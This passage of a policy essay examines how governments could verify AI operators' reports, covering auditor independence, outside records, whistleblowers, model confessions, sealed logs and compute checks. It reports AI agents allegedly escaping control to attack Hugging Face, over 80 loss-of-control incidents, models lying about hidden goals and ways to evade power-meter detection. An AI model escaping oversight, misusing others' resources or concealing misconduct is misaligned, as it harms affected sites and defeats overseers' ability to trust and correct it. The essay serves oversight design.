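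The best evidence on how to make auditors more accurate comes from factory pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

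The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effect of repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than a developer's safeguards, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The experiment is still a strong argument for letting the state choose the auditor. New York already divides the cost of its AI office among large developers, and a state could pay for audits the same way. A developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement.

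Because there are few frontier developers, their auditors could also come to depend too heavily on each one for fees. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm whose only work was auditing five frontier developers for $1 million each would receive 20% of its fees from each client. To get below either limit, it would need a good deal of work for other clients or fees from a common fund.

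There are also few experts, and they change jobs. Of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but the prospect of one can also discourage an auditor from criticising a possible employer. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text in CalMatters bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable opinion and apply to the company days later.

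Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms.

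These rates do not describe all audits, because the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. An opinion without enough evidence may also be correct. But the rates are worrying for a profession that has detailed standards and has been inspected for two decades. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet, so their early work will probably be worse, and inspections would be needed to find out how much worse.

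Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. California's registry is a weaker version. The agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, but the act does not provide for routine inspections. Few people would be able to report misconduct, since the audited company may be the only one outside the audit firm to see the report, and it has no reason to object to a flattering one. A government could instead pick one audit in ten at random and have another team repeat part of it from the auditor's files.

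### Private auditors under a government licence

Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government should license and oversee private auditors to certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Specialists could revise the standards faster than a legislature can, and companies would have a commercial reason to accept them.

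A company that wants certification mainly for the legal protection would look for the least demanding certifier. The government would have to notice that the certifier was lax and withdraw its licence, which requires much of the expertise that private bodies were supposed to supply. Victims might also lose a claim because of a certificate that turned out to be worthless.

SB 813 originally offered a similar bargain. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. An early version in CalMatters gave certified developers a defence to claims for injury or property damage, and a later one required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final act, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects victims better but gives companies less reason to volunteer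 for an audit.

The software industry objects that states are creating different rules. A developer could face an annual audit in Illinois, a new set of approved auditors in California and perhaps state-assigned evaluators. The direct cost would be modest for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, three audits at $1 million each would take 0.6% of it. The shortage of experts is a better reason to avoid duplication, because a team that repeats an audit for a second state cannot examine another company in the meantime.

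California's SB 813 partly answers the objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. States could go further and agree on a single file of evidence. An auditor would compare the monitor's records with the agents' logs once, then write a short opinion for each state on whether the result satisfied that state's law.

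OpenAI and Anthropic have already supported some outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues report that the two companies assessed the safety of each other's systems, that METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and that OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Concerns from Anthropic and others also led to amendments of the Illinois bill. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

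Those companies can afford an audit, but the wholesaler from the earlier examples cannot sensibly spend $300,000 to check an agent that buys $1.3 million of supplies a quarter. The wholesaler's accountant could instead compare the agent's payments with the bank statements when preparing the annual accounts. A government auditor could then visit a small random selection of such businesses, along with any whose figures looked wrong.

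## Checking completeness: outside records and insiders

An inspector cannot find a payment that the wholesaler's report leaves out by checking the listed payments against bank records, even if the inspector checks all 46,000. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong dates or amounts because a list with a missing entry looks normal.

To find an omission, the inspector needs a second list that somebody else made. With two lists, a government can estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose a steward reports 40 incidents in a year, outside organisations complain about 25, and 10 are on both lists. The steward reported 10 of the 25 incidents that outsiders noticed, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, the total would be about 100. The two lists cover 55 different incidents, so about 45 would be on neither.

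Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate of missing incidents too low. A steward could also copy outsiders' complaints into its own reports and appear to have found nearly everything, so it should state in each report whether it found the incident before or after somebody complained.

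### How nuclear inspectors learned to look for undeclared work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced this problem with nuclear weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency inspect it. Before the 1990s, inspectors mainly visited declared facilities and checked the material there against the operator's records. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb in places it had not declared, including buildings on a site they regularly visited. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes this as the flaw in inspecting one facility at a time.

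After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons-usable material and related facilities. Britain told an IAEA conference that year that Iraq had still tried to conceal its activities. A speaker in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American national laboratory, says that any verification starts with a declaration and that Iraq's "was not the most reliable". An unreliable declaration is still useful, because inspectors who find an undeclared building know at once that the declaration is wrong.

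As a first step, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed between 1991 and 1993 that existing agreements gave the agency the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. The IAEA now defines its safeguards as measures to verify "the correctness and the completeness" of countries' declarations. This reference calls correctness "accuracy".

Inspectors need the means to find hidden work as well as the right to look for it. A programme called "93 + 2" set out to provide those means, and the IAEA dates its conclusion to May 1997, when the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, and its production of parts for machines such as centrifuges. It reports exports of specialised equipment too, and the agency can ask the importing country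 to confirm a delivery, which lets it check one country's report against another's. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take dust samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

The additional evidence lets the agency reach a stronger conclusion. In 2006, it inspected 78 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Its statement for that year, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, concluded only that *declared* nuclear material in those countries had remained in peaceful use. With the protocol, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. It had done so for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of undeclared material, which doesn't prove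 that none exists.

A government checking AI reports should likewise publish two separate findings. It could write, "The payments that Northfield Wholesale reported match its bank's records," and then, "We found no sign of unreported agents after checking its bank and its cloud company." If nobody had checked a steward's outside records, the steward would get only the first finding.

A country can refuse the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021, but a statute would bind every steward within its reach. However, AI is easier to hide than uranium. Enrichment requires a large plant and contaminates it, but someone can copy a model to a rented computer, run it for a week and delete it. A government would therefore have to depend more on records that other businesses keep for their own reasons.

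### Records that the steward does not control

Several kinds of outside record could reveal an omission, and each can also differ from an honest steward's report.

| Outside record | What it could reveal | Innocent reasons for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Machines that the register doesn't list, or a busy week that the logs don't explain | The account also runs the company's website; a reseller bills several customers together |
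| Electricity bills | Heavy use at a data centre in a month with no reported training | Hot weather, other tenants, or a rise in ordinary customer traffic |
| Chip purchases | More hardware than the reported work would need | Chips in storage, awaiting installation, broken or resold |
| Payments | Unreported purchases, or a second cloud account | Refunds, payments that cleared in a different quarter, employees using the same account |
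| Complaints from affected sites | A break-in or false message that the steward missed or concealed | The visitor was a person, another company's agent or someone using the steward's name |
| Other governments' files | An incident that the steward reported elsewhere | Different definitions, deadlines or ways of counting |

For the wholesaler, the inspector would naturally start with the bank. Say its records show 46,310 payments, 310 more than the report. A net 250 of these were payments that the agent sent in one quarter and the bank cleared in another, which the inspector can confirm from the reports for the neighbouring quarters. Employees made another 40 by hand from the same account. The last 20 went to a cloud company that isn't in the agent's register entry. The agent has been renting its own machines since April, which the inspector would not have learned from the agent's own report.

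An inspector who treated all 310 as suspicious would have wasted the wholesaler's time. A government should therefore ask for an explanation before it opens an investigation, and should record common harmless differences so that its staff don't rediscover them every quarter.

Records of electricity use and chip purchases are useful for checking only the largest stewards, since an agent that buys cardboard boxes uses little of either. They could also help officials find developers that never register. The frontier laws apply above a computing threshold, and the company usually knows best whether it has passed it. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI. A large chip purchase would give officials a reason to ask a third company about its training runs, although they would need further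 technical evidence to work out how much computation the chips had done.

An affected site has already caught something that a developer missed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. According to the complaint, OpenAI has itself said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Even an honest incident list compiled by OpenAI the day after the attack would have left out the most serious incident.

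Other sites could supply similar evidence. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists targets that include the University of New Mexico's digital library, an Australian government healthcare database and Georgia's vote-count data, which an agent allegedly reached by bypassing a paywall. These are allegations, but each site should have records of its visitors, which investigators could compare with the companies' logs.

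But site owners often cannot tell who was behind a visit. They may see only an IP address that belongs to a cloud company. Similarly, the Philadelphia police had a false tip in their system for months without knowing that an AI wrote it. A government could let site owners submit the time and IP address of a suspicious visit, then ask the cloud company which registered agent was using that address. This would be quicker than expecting a site owner, such as a librarian, to work out which AI company to contact.

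Outside records also create a privacy problem. The wholesaler's bank statements show what it pays its staff and suppliers, and a government that collected such statements from every steward would attract thieves. The government could first ask the bank for only the number and total value of the payments, and request individual entries if those figures differed from the report.

A determined steward could still conceal activity by using a relative's bank account or a cloud company abroad. Outside records make this harder because the steward has to mislead more people or persuade them to help, and any of them might later talk.

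### Demanding documents

The government will get some records only by compelling someone to hand them over. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the agency had said it was investigating the companies as part of a probe it began that summer.

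The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and also for marketing materials and privacy policies. The mixture makes sense because the agency is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices and has no general authority over AI safety. If a company told customers that it kept its test agents under strict control while its own files recorded repeated escapes, the two sets of documents together might show deception. This power would be harder to apply to an incident that contradicted no promise and harmed no consumer.

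The FTC also planned to send demands to other organisations and to question executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that by 26 October the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed companies. Demands to third parties are especially useful for checking completeness, because if a developer leaves an email to a testing partner out of its answer, the partner still has a copy.

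Cloud companies can serve the same purpose. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. That study concerned competition, but the FTC can use the same power without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A government with a similar power could ask a developer what computers it had rented, ask the cloud companies the same question, and compare the answers.

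A subpoena does not guarantee a useful reply. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" when several states subpoenaed it over users' safety in June. It used almost the same words about the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

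No court has ruled on those claims, and companies can have legitimate reasons to resist a demand, for example if it covers legal advice or an unfixed security flaw. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. That statement does not address whether OpenAI withheld documents.

Even so, the investigation produced a useful count. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An investigator can now ask for the date of each incident and see which ones are missing from the files. The count does not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, because most escapes that hurt nobody would fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

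Officials can also choose their targets unfairly. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. A stewardship law could reduce suspicion of favouritism by making some demands routine. Each year, the government would choose stewards at random and ask their banks and cloud companies for the same short list of records.

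The Trump administration has also announced a broader duty. In October, the president's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, declared that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. This duty could fill many of the gaps in the state laws, but it will be hard to enforce unless a statute or formal rule specifies which incidents count and what the penalty is.

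### What insiders add

Some omissions leave no trace outside the company. A developer might run a test, dislike the result and leave it out of its report. The bank and the cloud company would notice nothing unusual, but the people who ran the test would know.

Research on fraud suggests that insiders are an important source of information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In their count, employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The employees' share was roughly three times as high in health care as elsewhere, probably in large part because whistleblowers there can often claim part of the money the government recovers.

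The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases, mostly of people defrauding their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and just over half of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed more than a fifth of all cases. External audits exposed 3%. Both studies include only discovered frauds, so they cannot show how often an employee sees a fraud and says nothing.

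### Who California protects

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, and reports it to a government agency. The law also protects a smaller group of "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken any law.

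If a payroll clerk and a safety researcher at a developer learn that the company has failed to report a critical safety incident, the law protects both when they tell the attorney general. If they learn instead that a new model could probably help an amateur make a nerve agent, the law clearly protects only the researcher. A contractor at the same developer probably has no protection in either case.

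The San Francisco Public Press reads the law more narrowly, as protecting only employees in critical safety roles. The Institute for Law & AI is more convincing, because it traces the wider protection to California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 left in place. The difference matters for completeness because an unreported incident is usually a breach of the law, so under the institute's reading any employee would be protected in reporting it.

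Legislators narrowed these protections shortly before they passed the bill. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature described protections for employees and contractors, and a later one lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The Public Press reports that early drafts also covered board members, and that amendments replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025. It could not establish who had asked for the changes. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his staff declined to name the people involved.

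An employee has to judge whether a danger meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk, but a reasonable belief is enough, even if the prediction does not come true. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy complained to the paper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was catastrophic enough, which overstates the difficulty. Still, the institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can protect someone who warns of a serious danger to one person.

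Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the Public Press that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly, and that companies feared for their trade secrets. Those fears would justify limits on what a worker may publish, but they are a weaker reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the attorney general, who can keep a trade secret confidential. The Public Press also found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors who report a safety hazard before anyone is hurt.

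The exclusion matters because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Some contractors might qualify anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers, and the institute thinks a full-time, long-term contractor could argue in court that they qualify. But people need to know whether the law protects them before they decide whether to report.

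### Whether the protection works in practice

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Greenberg Traurig lists damages, court orders and legal fees among the remedies, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long litigation over what an employee can recover. The state can also fine the employer, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. The maximum fine for other breaches of SB 53 is $1 million.

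An employee's shares in the company can matter more than salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address companies taking back shares in this way, so a future law should.

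Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. An employee who makes a report receives monthly updates, and the company's directors hear about the reports every quarter. This could get a problem fixed quickly, but the institute warns that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the employee. If only six people worked on a safety test, the company could easily work out which of them reported a problem with it.

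SB 53 provides for covered employees to report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own reports. That office is best placed to notice that an incident is missing from its files. A stewardship law should send the insider's report and the steward's report to the same office, with the insider's name removed.

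Whistleblower protection should also cover contractors, outside testers and employees of any steward. The wholesaler's bookkeeper may be the only person who notices that the agent has opened a second account, and should be protected whether or not the account could cause fifty deaths.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a claim of retaliation. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

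The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

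OpenAI did not say publicly which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, because a leaked security flaw could cause the kind of harm that safety researchers want to prevent. But evaluators need employees to speak freely if they are to learn what a company's account leaves out. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other employees might now tell the next evaluator less.

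SB 53 might not have helped the researchers. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. METR is a private organisation, so a conversation with it would not obviously qualify, although complaints the researchers made inside OpenAI might.

A law could avoid some of this uncertainty by treating an approved auditor as a protected recipient. Employees could give the auditor anything relevant through a secure system, without guessing which details were too sensitive. If the company dismissed someone who had spoken to the auditor within the past year, it would have a few days to send the government its reasons and supporting evidence. An official could then see the disputed messages that newspaper readers cannot see.

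### Asking the AI

An inspector can also question the AI, as a court visitor questions a ward. Developers have experimented with training models to answer honestly about their own misconduct, with some impressive results.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing in the confession can lower the reward for the main answer, so the model has less incentive to hide a broken instruction. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

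The 4.4% figure is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked more than a fifth of its misconduct. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly. Many of the failures seemed to happen because the model did not detect that it had broken an instruction.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method on GPT-4.1. They trained it to admit factual mistakes when asked, then gave it a secret harmful goal alongside an ordinary task and questioned it about its aims. They scored its answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed goals and false accusations. The trained model scored 0.98, while the original model lied and scored 0. Practice at admitting small mistakes carried over to hidden goals, which is encouraging. But the researchers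 had instructed the model to pursue those goals, and a model that developed its own goal might respond differently.

Both experiments also relied on a developer that wanted honest answers. A steward with something to hide could train the AI to lie, so an inspector who heard the AI deny everything could not tell whether it had behaved well or was lying as trained.

Another difficulty is that a copy of the purchasing agent that starts work on Tuesday may know nothing of what another copy did on Monday. If the inspector shows it Monday's log, it can comment on the log, but so could any other model. Questions are useful at the end of each task, while the copy that did the work still has the full record. The steward would have to build those questions into the agent and store the answers where the steward itself could not edit them.

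A model's statements about an action can also be inconsistent with its behavior. In AISI's replay of the July attack, Claude Mythos 5's stated view that such an attack would be harmful was a poor predictor of what it did.

Confessions could still save inspectors a lot of reading. If the wholesaler's agent broke a rule in 46 of its 46,000 purchases, confessed to 90% of these breaches and wrongly confessed in 1% of the other purchases, it would make about 41 true confessions and 460 false ones. Only about one in twelve would be true, but the inspector would have about 500 purchases to examine instead of 46,000.

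The inspector would then check each confession against the bank's records and the supplier's copy of the order. A government should not fine a steward on the AI's word alone, because many of the confessions would be false. It should also give no weight to an AI's statement that the steward's report is complete. The AI may never have seen the report, and it would not know about agents the steward runs elsewhere.

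## Technical evidence: sealed logs, computing records and hardware

An inspector who checks an agent's confession against the steward's log needs to know that nobody edited the log beforehand. Cryptography can establish this with little computation. It can also help to check how a developer trained a model and which model answered a request, but those methods are newer and most need more computation.

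### Sealing a log

The basic tool is a hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent logs four events in an hour. The steward's software computes a fingerprint for each entry. It joins the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 and computes a fingerprint of the pair, then does the same for entries 3 and 4. It combines the two results into one fingerprint and sends that to the government. Months later, the steward edits entry 3 so that a $1,900 payment to a cloud company looks like $900. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, while real ones often have 64.

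| Item | Original log | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: paid $420 for boxes | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Entry 2: paid $1,150 for tape | b094 | b094 |
| Entry 3: paid the cloud company | $1,900: 2fa8 | $900: **d613** |
| Entry 4: spending limit blocked $2,600 | 9e57 | 9e57 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 41cb | 41cb |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | e80d | **5a72** |
| All four combined | 96f3 | **0b2e** |

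The government has the original result, 96f3, on file. An inspector who requests the log and repeats the calculation gets 0b2e, so somebody has changed the log. Deleting an entry or swapping two would also change the result.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it lets a steward prove one entry without showing the others. To prove entry 3, the steward hands over the entry and the fingerprints 9e57 and 41cb, from which the inspector can recalculate 96f3. With 46,000 payments in a quarter, the inspector would need at most 16 fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. The same structure already protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

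*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording the fingerprints of agents' logs on a blockchain, but accepts that a timestamping service or a public log could do the same job. A government that already runs a register hardly needs a blockchain. It would still be sensible for an independent timestamping service to keep copies of the fingerprints, in case an official loses or replaces one. *Mandato* (2026) notes that in the EU, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity.

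The seal proves only that the log has not changed since the steward lodged the fingerprint. A log still gets a valid fingerprint if the agent's software recorded a $1,900 payment as $900 from the start, or if the log omits a second agent. The steward can also edit the log until it sends the fingerprint, so a daily seal would leave up to 24 hours for tampering. Sealing every minute would add little work, because the steward sends only one short string each time.

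A steward could also destroy the log. The government would know that a record had existed but could not recover it. A statute should therefore penalise a missing log as heavily as an altered one.

### Adding up the compute

An inspector can check whether a developer has passed the computing threshold in the frontier laws by comparing the amount of computation the developer declared with the amount its chips could have done. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the second amount, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved.

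Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that on average:

50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

If the developer has declared one training run of 1.0 × 10^26 operations, it still has to explain almost 0.6 × 10^26 operations, or about a third of the total. However, each input to this calculation could be wrong.

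| Input | Figure used | Possible error | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 5,000 were broken or in storage | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Time | 90 days | Nine days of stoppages | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed | 10^15 a second | Chips ran twice as fast by using less precise numbers | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Use | 40% | The true figure was 30% or 50% | 1.2 or 1.9 × 10^26 |

Purchase records and site visits can confirm the number of chips, and machine records can confirm how long they ran. The rate of use is harder to check because it depends on how well the developer's software keeps the chips busy. If the rate was only 26%, the gap would disappear.

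The declared figure may also be too low for an innocent reason. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a company declares as 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, this developer's chips would have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations for the 1.0 × 10^26 it declared, which would explain nearly all of the discrepancy. The European Commission allows developers to leave such repetition out of their estimates, along with safety tests and some failed experiments whose results they discard. It also accepts an error of 30% either way.

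That tolerance is wide enough to hide another model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is about 6% of what these chips did in the quarter. The accounts would be more useful for ruling out a run at the American threshold of 10^26, because the unexplained third is too small for a run that large. The developer could spread the run over two quarters, though, so an inspector should carry any unexplained remainder forward to the next quarter.

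A government can catch a careless declaration by making a second estimate. For many language models, training takes about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the number of tokens in the training data, measured in operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.0 × 10^26 operations, which matches the declared figure. However, the developer supplies both the parameter count and the token count. Such estimates are also harder for complex designs, as the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses.

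If the developer says that the remaining third kept answering customers' requests, a power meter could help test the claim. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips caught, within a day, most training runs hidden behind such work. The best evasion the researchers found went undetected in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A meter is much worse at counting operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the operator controls the chips' speed and number formats, and that the meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

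### Re-running parts of a training run

An inspector can confirm the declared work by repeating some of it. The idea of enforcing AI rules this way goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit proposed that the built-in software on AI chips should save a copy of the model's weights at random moments and record its fingerprint. The developer would keep a "training transcript" with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each one. Governments would also track who owns the chips, so that a company could not train on chips it had kept secret.

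The proposal works best for the largest runs. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year. By 2023 chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit presented the plan as a set of research problems.

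One of those problems was how to check the transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small rounding differences would add up until the two results no longer matched. The differences stay small over a few steps, so the inspector repeats short segments instead. The developer saves the model's complete state at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and lodges their fingerprints. The inspector then chooses some segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

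*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three very small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some simulated trainers mislabelled data or tampered with the training, and others fabricated runs. The system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the network, so a government should repeat a failed check before accusing anybody.

If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 20 checks, the inspector would have an 88% chance of catching a developer who fabricated 10% of the run, but only an 18% chance of catching one who fabricated 1%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from training statistics, which would be easier to collect, but this method could not detect a fabricated run that copied figures from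 a genuine one.

Each spot-check took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network, mainly because the inspector also trained a reference model. A government would not pay to train a second frontier model for comparison, so it would have to rely on spot-checks without a full reference run. It would also have to watch for forged records, since earlier research found ways to make some that passed such checks and took less computation than honest training.

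*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Its software records every step of a training run and replays about 1% of the steps. On language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected secret additions, removals and substitutions of training data with near certainty whenever the amount changed was large enough to poison the model. The software increased the 2-billion-parameter model's training time by at most 19% and its memory use by at most 11%.

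Checking 1% of steps can be enough to catch a cheat, who usually has to alter many of them. If 500 steps secretly used other data, the chance that replaying a random 1% of steps would miss them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, though it would probably miss a single altered step.

The practical version of this system relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory that wants to publish its results, but a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and a reason to cheat might be able to tamper with the program. The government would want the signing program to run on hardware that the company doesn't control.

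### Checking which model gave an answer

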